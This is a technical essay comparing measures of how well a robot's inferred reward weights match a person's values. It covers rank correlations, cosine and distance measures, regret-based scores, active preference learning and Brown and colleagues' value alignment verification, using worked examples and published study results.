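Spearman's coefficient, usually written ρ (rho), is the main alternative to tau. It measures how far each goal is from its correct position. If d is the difference between a goal's two ranks, then without ties

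ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With four goals, Spearman's ρ is 1 − Σd²/10. In the first example above, resources move up two places while exploration and devices each drop one, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 0.4. Swapping the top two goals and the bottom two moves every goal by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.6. Tau is 0.33 in both cases because each has two pairs in the wrong order.

Spearman's coefficient penalizes a single badly misplaced goal more heavily than tau does. It's also slightly finer, with 11 possible values for four goals instead of seven. But tau is easier to interpret because it converts directly into the share of goal pairs that the estimate orders correctly. Ties cause the same problems for both coefficients. For true values of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and an estimate of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), giving equal goals their average rank yields a Spearman's ρ of 0.77, and a uniform estimate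 leaves ρ undefined.

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) compares the values of 112 people in seven countries with the answers of five language models, using a list of 56 values from psychology. Its "Alignment Ranking" sorts the values by the size of the gap between the human and the model on each one. This identifies the worst disagreements, but it doesn't test whether people and models put the values in the same order. Tau would measure that, and it would be much less coarse with 56 values, which form 1,540 pairs, than on a short list.

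### What an order keeps and what it discards

The best argument for comparing orders is that people may be more certain of the order of their goals than of exact percentages. A commander might know that bombs matter more than gold without being able to say whether the weights are 60% and 10% or 45% and 20%. Treating those percentages as exact would count the commander's uncertainty as the robot's error.

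This argument is weak for the robot's estimates in the Scout Exploration Game, where the experimenters chose the true percentages and knew them exactly. It's stronger for the sliders participants used to report what they thought the scouts valued. When a participant moves one slider, the interface rescales the others to keep the total at 100%. Some of the final percentages therefore result from this rescaling, but it never changes the order of the sliders that the participant left alone.

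Tau also ignores the overall size of the weights, so an experimenter doesn't have to normalise them first.

Kendall's tau still depends on the features' units. In the earlier example, the driver gives time a weight of 2 and fuel a weight of 1. If the experimenter measures fuel in a unit four times as large, each fuel score shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the weight on fuel has to rise to 4 to describe the same choices. Fuel now outranks time, so tau between the two sets of weights is −1, even though the driver hasn't changed. Comparing goals by rank therefore only makes sense if both value vectors use the same features in the same units.

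The larger drawback is that tau ignores how much more one goal matters than another. AgreeStat, which covers statistics for agreement between raters, lists insensitivity to small changes in the raw ratings as a traditional problem of rank-based measures. For value vectors, tau can miss large changes too, and it can react strongly to tiny ones.

This is because tau depends only on the order of the goals. The 24 possible orders divide the task value space, a tetrahedron, into 24 regions of equal size that meet at the centre, where the weights are equal. An estimate can move a long way inside one region without changing tau, but a tiny step across a boundary changes it by a third. The scouts' estimates start at the centre, so in the first few rounds a small error in the weights can put the goals in almost any order. Two different value vectors can have a tau of 1, so tau isn't a distance in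 the task value space, although Yuan and colleagues describe alignment in their diagram as closing a distance.

Suppose a commander's true values are 0.49 for time, 0.48 for exploration, 0.02 for devices and 0.01 for resources. One robot infers (0.48, 0.49, 0.02, 0.01), which is wrong by 0.01 on two goals. Another infers (0.49, 0.02, 0.48, 0.01), giving almost no weight to exploration and nearly half to devices, which the commander barely cares about. Each estimate has one pair of goals in the wrong order, so both robots get a tau of 0.67.

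## Comparing the weights: angle and distance

A direct comparison of the weights distinguishes those two robots. The first estimate is a straight-line distance of 0.014 from the commander's true values, and the second is 0.65 away. The formulas below give several ways to measure the gap between two value vectors. In them, w is the inferred vector, w* is the true one, n is the number of goals, and ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

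| Measure | Formula | Score for a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alignment | w·w* / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖) | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² | 0 |
| Summed absolute difference | Σ of the sizes of wᵢ − wᵢ*, ignoring sign | 0 |
| Mean squared error | Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² / n | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | Cosine alignment after subtracting each vector's own average from its weights | 1 |

In the next table, the true values are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), estimate A is (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22), and estimate B is (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The last column gives the scores of a robot that has learned nothing and weights every goal at 0.25.

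| | A | B | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.67 | 0 or undefined |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.8 | Undefined |
| Cosine alignment | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.913 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Summed absolute difference | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean squared error | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |

For B, multiplying the matching weights and adding them up gives 0.29. Both vectors have a length of √0.30, so the cosine is 0.29/0.30, or 0.967, and the angle is about 15 degrees. A's angle is 19 degrees.

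A is better on tau and Pearson correlation, and B is better on every other measure. This is because A lies only a fifth of the way along the straight line from equal weights to the true weights. It has the goals in the right order and the gaps between them in the right proportions, but each gap is a fifth of its true size. The commander cares four times as much about time as about resources, whereas in A the ratio is about 1.3. B has the weights for time and exploration exactly right but swaps the other two. A robot that only has to report its commander's priorities in order would do better with A. If it has to decide how many minutes a device is worth, the sizes of the weights matter too, and neither estimate gets that trade-off right.

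### What each measure ignores

Cosine alignment ignores the overall size of the weights, which doesn't affect the choice of plan. Doubling every weight in A leaves its cosine at 0.946 but raises its Euclidean distance from 0.179 to 0.518, so the distance measures need normalised weights.

Whether the two measures agree also depends on how the weights are normalised. If both vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two measures always rank estimates in the same order. If the weights sum to 1 instead, the rankings can differ. With two goals and true values of (0.8, 0.2), the estimates (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are equally far from the truth, but their cosines are 0.991 and 0.987. Cosine gives a higher score to a robot that exaggerates a strong preference than to one that understates it by the same amount.

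When the weights sum to 1, half the summed absolute difference is the share of weight on the wrong goals, which is 16% for A and 10% for B. The summed difference doesn't reflect whether the error is concentrated or spread out. An estimate that was off by 0.05 on each of the four goals would have the same summed difference as B, but its Euclidean distance would be 0.1 instead of 0.141, because squaring penalises large errors more heavily.

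Mean squared error ranks estimates in the same order as Euclidean distance, but its size depends heavily on the number of goals. For a person drawn at random from the task value space, guessing equal weights gives an average error of about 0.038 with four goals and 0.008 with ten. An error of 0.008 could therefore be a good result with four goals but no better than guessing equal weights with ten.

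Pearson correlation ignores how far the robot's estimate has moved from equal weights. It subtracts the average weight, which is always 0.25 for four weights that sum to 1. The score therefore depends only on the angle between the estimate and the true weights, measured from the centre of the tetrahedron of possible weights. If the true weights were (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), an estimate of (0.253, 0.251, 0.249, 0.247) would get a perfect score. Adding a constant to every weight doesn't change the correlation either, even though it can change which plan is best.

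All five measures treat the goals interchangeably, so an error of 0.1 on bombs counts the same as an error of 0.1 on gold. They also ignore which plans are available, so similar weights can produce very different behaviour.

### Cosine alignment in robotics

Researchers who teach robots from comparisons between trajectories have relied heavily on cosine, which they call the alignment metric. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) generate a random vector as the true preferences of a simulated user. The simulated user answers the robot's questions according to that vector, and the robot updates its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible value vector. Bıyık and Sadigh represent this belief by 1,000 sampled vectors, average them, and compute the cosine between the average and the true vector. They plot this score against the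 number of questions to show how fast the robot learns with each method of choosing questions.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) draws 100 true vectors from the surface of a sphere, so each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. It uses alignment to compare two ways of choosing questions. The first is the volume-removal method of Sadigh and colleagues, which has the flaw that its criterion rates a choice between two identical trajectories as an ideal question. The second chooses questions by the information they are expected to provide, and it produced faster learning in all four simulated tasks. The paper computes the cosine for each of 100 sampled vectors and averages the results, whereas Bıyık and Sadigh average the vectors first. Both papers credit their formula to Sadigh and colleagues, but the two formulas can give very different scores.

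Later experiments used the same measure with different kinds of questions. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let users show with a slider how strongly they preferred one trajectory to another. In a driving simulation with ten features and 284 runs per method, alignment after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 without it when the robot chose informative questions, and 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 without it when the robot chose questions at random.

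Wilde and colleagues explain in an appendix that alignment measures how well the robot has learned the reward function itself, so the score doesn't depend on the test scenario. A robot with exactly the right weights could plan well in any kitchen or on any road with the same features. But calculating alignment requires knowing the true weight vector, so the researchers use it only in simulation.

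### The score of a robot that knows nothing

In the example, equal weights have a cosine of 0.913 with the true values, so a score that high does not by itself show that the inference succeeded. Equal weights score well because vectors with no negative weights all point into the same corner of space. With four goals that sum to 1, the cosine between equal weights and the true values is 1/(2‖w*‖). Its minimum is 0.5, which occurs only when a person cares about a single goal. It is 0.77 for the hurried commander and averages about 0.81 for a person drawn at random from the task value space.

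Under the value vectors assumed in the discussion of ties, the scouts' equal starting weights would have had an average cosine of about 0.76 before the commander answered anything. A final score of 0.85 would then look excellent by itself but would represent only modest learning. (Cosine would at least have handled the ties without trouble, since two equal weights are just two numbers.)

Random guesses also score high on cosine similarity when weights are positive. Wilde and Alonso-Mora draw each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 for their simulated users and the estimates. With many features, the cosine between two independent vectors drawn this way is close to 0.75.

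A random guess scores lower on average when weights can be negative as well as positive. If every direction is equally likely, each vector is as likely as its opposite, so the cosine between a random guess and the true weights averages zero. With four features, a random guess exceeds 0.9 only about 2% of the time. A score of 0.9 is therefore much stronger evidence in an experiment like *Asking Easy Questions* than in one where all the weights are positive.

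But when weights are signed, a robot can score well just by learning what the person likes and dislikes. A robot that gets every sign right and gives all four features weights of the same size would have an average cosine of about 0.85, even with no information about how much each feature matters. In many tasks the signs are obvious. For example, nearly all drivers want to avoid hitting other cars. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), another driving study, builds its questions from "plausible" reward functions and excludes those that reward crashing. In such a task, it makes sense to compare the robot's estimate with a guess by somebody who knows the task but not the person.

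Experimenters should report the score of an uninformed guess beside the robot's own. They can also express the difference as a share of the possible improvement. On cosine, A covers 38% of the gap between equal weights and a perfect score, and B covers 62%. On Euclidean distance, the figures are 20% and 37%. A reader would not conclude from these percentages that the robot has nearly finished learning, but might from the raw cosines of 0.946 and 0.967.

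### Same preferences, different numbers

Like tau, angles and distances depend on how the experimenter defines the features. If the experimenter starts counting devices in pairs, every weight on devices has to double to give each plan the same reward as before. The true values become (0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1), A becomes (0.28, 0.26, 0.48, 0.22) and B becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). A now has the higher cosine, 0.956 against 0.940. If the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, A is also closer to the true values in Euclidean distance, 0.158 against 0.185. The result reverses because the change of unit makes B's error on devices count for more.

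The meaning of equal weights also depends on the units, so using them as the uninformed guess is neutral only if the units are. For example, if devices are counted in pairs, equal weights give each pair the weight that each single device would otherwise get.

Splitting a feature has a similar effect. The experimenter could replace "devices inspected" with four features, one for each quarter of the map. A commander who doesn't care where the devices are would give each a weight of 0.2. The rewards are again unchanged, but any error in the devices weight now appears four times in the vector. The cosines are 0.956 for A and 0.940 for B, the same as after doubling the weight.

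When features are correlated, some errors in the weights make no difference to the person. If area explored and devices inspected always rose and fell together by equal amounts, only the total weight on the two would affect any choice. An estimate of (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) would then agree with the true values about every possible plan, yet its cosine is 0.877, which is lower than the cosine for a robot that knows nothing. The robot couldn't correct this error, because no answer from the commander could reveal it.

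*Asking Easy Questions* scales every feature to have a variance of 1 when the robot acts at random. A weight then measures how much the person cares about a typical random variation in that feature. This is better than using arbitrary units, but the weights depend on how the robot behaves at random. If random movements almost never bring an arm near its target, the feature for reaching the target varies little, and scaling it up makes its weight small even for someone who cares about little else. Scaling each feature separately also doesn't remove correlations between features.

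### What the average of a belief leaves out

The average of a robot's belief can match the true weights even if the robot gives those weights zero probability. Suppose it gives 50% probability to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and 50% to (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1). The average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which matches the true weights exactly, so it gets a perfect score on every measure in the table. But the two candidates have cosines of only 0.861 and 0.791 with the true weights, an average of 0.826. For comparison, a belief spread evenly over the whole tetrahedron has an average cosine of about 0.74, although its mean, equal weights, has a cosine of 0.913.

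In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) average the cosines instead of the vectors because a single comparison can give the mean vector a perfect score while the robot still knows very little. If a person's answer rules out exactly the half of all directions that point away from the true vector, the remaining directions are symmetrical around the true vector, so their mean points straight at it. With the nine features used in their human study, the average cosine at that stage would be only 0.27.

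When every sampled vector has length 1, the average cosine equals the cosine of the mean vector multiplied by the mean vector's length. If the belief is spread out, vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel, which shortens the mean and lowers the average cosine. The cosine of the mean divides by this length, so it doesn't reflect how spread out the belief is.

The average cosine reduces a belief to one number, and two quite different beliefs can have the same average. Mirenzi and Admoni instead use the earth mover's distance to compare what the robot believes with what its teacher thinks the robot believes. This distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one belief into the other.

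*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* also measures the probability that the belief gives to the exact true vector, and the total probability it gives to all vectors close to the true one. The second is easier to interpret, because the probability of any one vector is small when the belief is spread over many similar vectors, even if the robot is nearly right. For one simulated user, after 40 questions, letting the user skip part of a question raised the probability of the true vector from 0.012 to 0.016, and the total probability of vectors close to it from 0.6 to 0.8.

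### Measures in recent studies

Some newer work has moved away from comparing weights. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, still use the cosine of the mean for their 100 random reward functions per task. They also report how well the robot predicts answers it hasn't learned from, because other researchers had identified drawbacks in the alignment metric. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) has the robot choose its questions to improve whatever measure of alignment the designer picks. Its example measures compare predicted answers, whole reward functions and rankings of trajectories.

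*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) still begins with random weights. It draws 1,000 weight vectors, groups similar ones and uses the centres of the groups as ten varied simulated users. It then scores the learned reward functions in test environments by the difference in reward, the accuracy of the resulting policy, and Jaccard similarity, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. These scores need an uninformed baseline too. In one of the paper's two tasks, route planning on street maps, policy accuracy and Jaccard similarity were already around 90% before the robot had asked any questions, because every simulated user's weights strongly favoured reaching the destination.

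*ABC-Align* (2026), which studies language models rather than robots, uses squared error on the weights as a secondary measure. Its main text reports how often the learned weights predict the preferred option in 10,000 test pairs. The paper states that the squared error shows a consistent trend, but makes those results available only on request.

Mirenzi and Admoni still use cosine as a main measure, alongside regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred values. In their study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Each participant took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot could tell participants what it had learned, either by summarising its average belief or by correcting whatever they were most likely to have wrong. Corrections led to slightly better final alignment than summaries (0.24 standard deviations).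 The difference in how much regret participants removed in their own turns was 0.07 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

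## Comparing the behaviour the weights produce

An experimenter can also judge inferred weights by having the robot plan with them and scoring the resulting plan with the true weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora review the scores that robotics researchers calculate this way. In the formulas below, w* is the vector of true weights, T* is the best trajectory under w*, T′ is the best trajectory under the inferred weights, and R(T, w*) is the reward that w* gives to trajectory T.

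Suppose a commander's true values are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the robot infers (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), and the only plans are the dash and the sweep. The sweep is better for the commander, scoring 0.53 to the dash's 0.47. But the robot chooses the dash, which scores 0.55 to the sweep's 0.48 under its inferred weights.

| Measure | Formula | Score in the example | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned reward | R(T′, w*) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
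| Relative reward | R(T′, w*) / R(T*, w*) | 0.89 | 1 |
| Relative regret | 1 − relative reward | 0.11 | 0 |
| Absolute regret | R(T*, w*) − R(T′, w*) | 0.06 | 0 |

The robot's estimate has a cosine of 0.974 with the true values, but acting on it gives the commander a regret of 0.06. Equal weights have a lower cosine, 0.913, but zero regret because they favour the sweep. A robot that has learned nothing would therefore get a perfect regret score here. Regret, like cosine, should be compared with the score of an uninformed guess.

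Doubling the true weights doubles absolute regret but leaves relative reward unchanged. Adding 1 to every plan's reward would leave absolute regret at 0.06 but raise relative reward from 0.89 to 0.96. Relative reward therefore only makes sense if zero reward has a definite meaning. When all rewards are negative, researchers invert the ratio, and when some are positive and some negative, they have to normalise the rewards first.

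All of these scores depend on the planner as well as the weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, planned a simulated car's movements with a numerical optimiser that sometimes returned poor paths. They compared each result with a set of precomputed paths and used a precomputed path if it was better. Without that check, they would have attributed the optimiser's errors to the weights.

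The problem is harder to fix when the robot has to learn its policy by trial and error. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) considers tasks in which policy learning sometimes fails or gives very uneven results, and in which trying out a policy is expensive or dangerous. A good policy can also mislead researchers about the reward function, because they usually test a learned reward function through the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) show in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that the same reward function may fail to train a new policy from scratch.

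### Why different weights give the same plan

Suppose the robot starts with the commander's true values and gradually moves weight from devices to time. At a total shift of 0.04 it still chooses the sweep, but at 0.05 it switches to the dash, and regret jumps from 0 to 0.06. Shifting the remaining 0.15 changes neither the choice nor the regret, although cosine falls smoothly over the whole shift.

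The jump happens where the estimate crosses the plane that separates the weights favouring the sweep from those favouring the dash. More plans add more planes and cut the task value space into more regions, each containing the weights for which one plan is best. In earlier work, Wilde, Kulić and Smith called these equivalence regions. Regret is constant within a region and can change only at a boundary. (Estimate B from the discussion of cosine, (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2), lies exactly on the boundary. It scores both plans at 0.49, so the robot could choose either.)

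Something similar happens when a robot can move continuously. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot going round an obstacle, where many different weights lead to the tightest path it can manage on one side. The planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length gets high enough. Wilde, Kulić and Smith drew 3,000 random weight vectors for their simulated car and compared each with a user's true weights. The angular errors were spread evenly, but the errors in path cost clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate by any amount.

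Obstacles also cause problems for scores that compare the shapes of paths. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) measures the Hausdorff distance between the robot's path and one that a person demonstrated, which is the farthest that any point on either path lies from the other path. This can be calculated from a demonstration without knowing the true weights. But if the person doesn't mind which side of a pillar the robot passes, a path round the side they didn't demonstrate has a large Hausdorff distance and no regret.

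### A path-planning example

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example of the user who cares equally about short and smooth paths shows how much these jumps can matter. The robot moves at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of straight lines and circular arcs, and it can choose its turning radius within limits. The two features are the path's length and its total squared jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Both are costs, so the rewards are negative.

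| | True weights (0.5, 0.5) | Estimate (0.4, 0.6) | Estimate (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true weights | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Scene 1: returned reward | −5.84 | −5.92 | −6.36 |
| Scene 1: relative reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Scene 1: absolute regret | 0 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Scene 2: returned reward | −3.39 | −3.56 | −3.39 |
| Scene 2: relative reward | 1 | 0.95 | 1 (printed as .1) |
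| Scene 2: absolute regret | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

The printed relative reward of .1 must be a misprint for 1, because the estimate earns exactly as much as the true weights and has no regret. (The published tables also give the true weights a mean squared error of 0.01 against themselves, which should be 0.)

The scenes differ only in the robot's destination, but an experimenter who used regret would prefer the weights (0.4, 0.6) after scene 1 and (0.6, 0.4) after scene 2. An experimenter who tested only one scene would not see that the choice depends on the destination.

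### How bad the worst cases are

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two theorems about how misleading these measures can be. First, however close the cosine is to 1, unless it is exactly 1, there is no limit on how much reward the robot can lose. Second, a robot with a high relative reward in a training scene can have a relative reward as low as 0 in a test scene.

The theorem about cosine holds because a tiny error in the weights can cause a large loss when it is multiplied by a huge difference in features. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the robot infers (0.51, 0.49), for a cosine of 0.9998. Another plan scores 1,000 more than the best plan on the first feature and 1,030 less on the second. This plan is better than the best plan by 5.3 under the robot's weights, but worse by 15 under the true weights. If both feature differences were a thousand times larger, the loss would be 15,000.

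This argument holds only if the features are unbounded. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, regret can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences between the true and inferred weights. Under the inferred weights, the robot's plan scores at least as well as the plan that is best under the true weights. Any loss under the true weights therefore comes from the differences between the two sets of weights, each multiplied by a difference in features of at most 1. In the example of the dash and the sweep, the summed difference is 0.2 and the regret is 0.06. The theorem is a good reason not to treat cosine as a guarantee, but it doesn't mean that a robot with nearly correct weights is likely to do something terrible in an ordinary task.

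The theorem about test scenes holds because a training scene may never expose an error. If the scene has only one sensible path, the robot chooses it under every estimate and gets a relative reward of 1. Now suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the estimate is (0.6, 0.4), and a test scene offers two plans. One scores 1 on both features and is worth 1 to the person. The other scores 6 and −6, so it is worth nothing to the person but 1.2 by the robot's weights. The robot chooses the second plan and earns none of the available reward. This result again depends on the features, since with the same two sets of weights, a robot whose features could never be negative would always earn at least two thirds of the best possible reward.

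### How well one score predicts another

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also tested how closely the measures agree in three less contrived robot tasks: planning paths near people, driving beside another car, and serving drinks with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random vectors of positive weights, took some of them as users' true values, and treated all 100 as estimates. They calculated how strongly cosine correlated with relative reward across the estimates, and how strongly relative reward in one scene correlated with that in others. They repeated this with 40 sets of vectors, which gave 1,000 combinations of user and scene.

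| Task | Features | Cosine and relative reward: mean Pearson correlation (range) | Training and test reward: mean Pearson correlation (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 3 | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

Judging by these averages and their spread, a straight-line prediction from cosine would typically explain only about a quarter of the variation in reward. Cosine predicted reward almost perfectly for some users and scenes, but for others a higher cosine went with slightly lower reward. Some scenes were so easy that most estimates with a cosine above 0.5 did nearly as well as the true weights. In some path-planning scenes, however, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 produced less than a quarter of the normalised reward.

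Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the correlation between training and test reward weak for both path planning and driving. That is too harsh for driving, where the mean rank correlation is 0.76. A good estimate in one driving scene was therefore usually among the better ones in another, even if the relationship between the rewards wasn't linear.

The larger reservation is that these estimates were random vectors, not ones a robot had learned. A random vector is usually a poor estimate, and its errors can point in any direction. A learned estimate has to fit the person's answers, so its remaining errors should lie mostly in directions that those answers didn't test. The correlations could be higher or lower for learned estimates. The correlations also describe one user in one scene at a time, whereas a researcher comparing two algorithms averages over many users. The algorithm with the higher average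 cosine may well earn the higher average reward, even if cosine predicts reward poorly for any single user. The experiment is good evidence that cosine can't replace reward as a measure in an individual case, but it doesn't show how often published comparisons have picked the wrong algorithm, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge they didn't study.

Experiments with real learning do show the same gap, though. In the slider simulations of Wilde and colleagues, a robot that chose its questions to gain information reached a cosine of 0.86, while one that chose them to reduce regret reached 0.76. Both had a relative reward of 1 after rounding, so the difference in cosine made practically no difference to the driving.

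An earlier result looks much better for behaviour-based scores. Wilde, Kulić and Smith generated 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users and compared one training scene with five test scenes, in which the other car started from different positions. The error in path cost in the test scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with the same error in the training scene, but only 0.28 with the error in the weights. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. But in the later experiment, which used the same driving simulator, the correlation between training and test reward averaged only 0.48.

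The two results probably differ so much because the experiments measured different things. The figure of 0.92 seems to pool all the users, so it partly reflects some users being harder to satisfy than others in every scene. The later study calculated a separate correlation for each user. Wilde, Kulić and Smith also allowed negative weights, including some that reward a car for not following the road, and mistakes that extreme are likely to lead to bad driving in every scene. The lower figure is more relevant to an experimenter who wants to know whether a robot that has served one person well will continue to do so.

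### Learning aimed at a chosen measure

If many weight vectors lead to the same plan, a robot wastes questions by trying to tell them apart. Wilde, Kulić and Smith built a learner that avoids this by using regret to choose its questions. It takes two weight vectors that could both be right, finds the best path for each, and calculates the regret, or how bad each path would be for a person with the other vector. It adds the two regrets, multiplies the sum by the probability of both vectors, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest result. Whichever path the person rejects, the answer makes the robot less likely to make a potentially serious mistake.

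One study compared a regret-based learner with the information-based learner from *Asking Easy Questions*, running each 200 times with ten questions per run. In a driving task with four features, the information-based learner got closer to the true weights, but the two learners' paths were equally good. With more features, both made little progress on the weights, but the regret-based learner found clearly better paths. Its questions were also easier. In the four-feature task, simulated users answered them correctly with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for the information-based learner's questions.

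The difference was largest for a mobile robot in a building where the user had marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. The two learners were equally bad at finding the 19 weights (one for each area and one for time). But the regret-based learner found the best route in nearly all runs after five questions, while the information-based learner's routes still had an average error of about 0.15 after eight.

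The regret-based learner found the right route quickly but found out little about what the user valued elsewhere in the building. When Wilde, Kulić and Smith tested estimates on other starting points and destinations in the same building, neither the path error nor the weight error in training predicted how good the new routes would be. The features are local, so a robot learns little about areas that its training route could never sensibly cross.

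*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* extends the idea to any measure of alignment that a designer chooses. Ideally, the robot would ask the question that most improves the match between its estimate and the true reward function, but it doesn't know the true function. So it draws many candidate weight vectors from its current belief and uses the measure to score how well they match one another. For each possible question, it calculates how probable each answer is and how well the candidates would match given that answer, then asks the question with the best expected match. Once all the plausible candidates match on the chosen measure, the robot has no reason to ask more questions, even if the weights still differ.

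The paper tests versions aimed at predicted answers, whole reward functions and rankings of trajectories. In each test, the robot learned in one setting and the experimenters scored it in another. For example, one robot arm used comparisons of a different arm's movements to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient. In all three domains, every version tested beat a learner that only sought information about the weights.

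A learner aimed at a measure didn't always score best on it. In a synthetic task with 15 features, each version came first on its own measure. But in a task about learning what makes a good Reddit comment, the version aimed at predicting answers eventually overtook the version aimed at rankings on the ranking score. The paper suggests this may be because the robot plans only one question ahead. All the answers came from simulated users who followed the noisy-choice model. This matters because the robot maximises agreement among its own candidates, which can agree on the wrong answer if its model of how people choose is wrong.

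### Testing whether a robot is aligned

Someone deciding whether to use a robot may only need to know whether it is good enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test and look for the shortest set of questions that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones. They define alignment by the robot's policy. A policy π is aligned to within ε (epsilon) if

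V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

V*(s) is the highest expected reward, by the human's true values, that any policy can achieve from state s onwards, and V^π(s) is the expected reward of the robot's policy from the same state. The left-hand side is therefore regret, measured from every possible starting state, so a robot that does well on average but badly from one unusual state fails. Exact alignment means that ε is 0.

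Checking every state directly would be slow, so Brown and colleagues look for conditions on the robot's weights that guarantee exact alignment. They assume that the robot acts optimally by its own reward function and that its reward function uses the same features as the human's. The robot is then exactly aligned if its weights w′ satisfy

w′·(Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is best for the human there, and every action b that isn't. Φ(s,a) is the list of feature totals that the robot can expect if it takes action a and then follows the human's best policy, with later steps counting for less. Together, these inequalities mark out a region of acceptable value vectors.

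The inequality has to be strict because a tie isn't safe. The commander prefers the sweep, so in a choice between the two plans the only condition is that the robot's weights favour the sweep too. Estimate A, (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22), passes by 0.152. Estimate B is closer to the true values but fails, because it scores the two plans equally and a robot with those weights might choose the dash. A robot with no preferences can't pass for the same reason. Its weights are all zero, so every policy is optimal for it and it might do anything.

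Satisfying the conditions is enough for alignment but isn't always necessary. Suppose a person likes two plans equally and dislikes a third. A robot that ranks one of the good plans first, the bad plan second and the other good plan last will always do something the person likes, even though its ranking breaks one of the inequalities.

How a tester can check the conditions depends on what the robot is able to answer.

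| What the tester can ask for | What the test requires |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | One question |
| Its reward in particular states | At most one state for each feature, to solve for the weights |
| The total reward it expects from states and actions | At most k(d + 1) questions, where k is the number of features and d is the most states that one action can lead to |
| Its preference between two trajectories | Comparisons whose correct answers together imply the inequalities |
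| The action it takes in a state | No finite number of questions can prove exact alignment |

A robot's actions prove little about its values because it might choose correctly by luck. If a test covers five states, each with four actions of which one is best, a robot that acts at random passes about once in 1,000 attempts. Testing more states makes a lucky pass less likely but never impossible. Brown and colleagues therefore treat action-based tests as rules of thumb. On random grid worlds, tests that asked for the robot's weights or preferences classified every robot correctly. The best of three action-based tests, which used states along trajectories chosen to teach the human's values, was nearly perfect.

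A test can be very short if the tester picks the right questions. In one small grid world, reaching the goal adds 50 to the reward, each ordinary square subtracts 1 and each square of water subtracts 50. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering, and the other checks that it prefers wandering to entering water.

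Most people can't write down their weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests for simulated driving from people's choices between trajectories. To allow for small errors, they kept only the comparisons in which one trajectory seemed better by at least ε. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the simulated person's 100 comparisons. Accuracy fell to 72% in a pilot with real human choices, which is closer to how people would use such a test.

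Passing in one environment doesn't guarantee alignment in another, for the reasons in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's theorem about test scenes, but that theorem concerns scenes that nobody designed as tests. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially constructed environments are enough to check alignment to within ε in every environment with the same states and the same human reward function. The tester must be able to build those two environments and see everything the robot would do in them, which is realistic in a simulator but much less so for a physical robot.

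A pass or fail result leaves out most of what a researcher comparing learning algorithms wants to know. A robot that narrowly misses the threshold gets the same result as one with every priority reversed. A robot that improves steadily over 20 questions might still fail after each of the first 19. Two robots that both pass may have very different weights and behave differently in a new task. The researcher can get some idea from the failed questions of which trade-off the robot has wrong, but not of how wrong it is.

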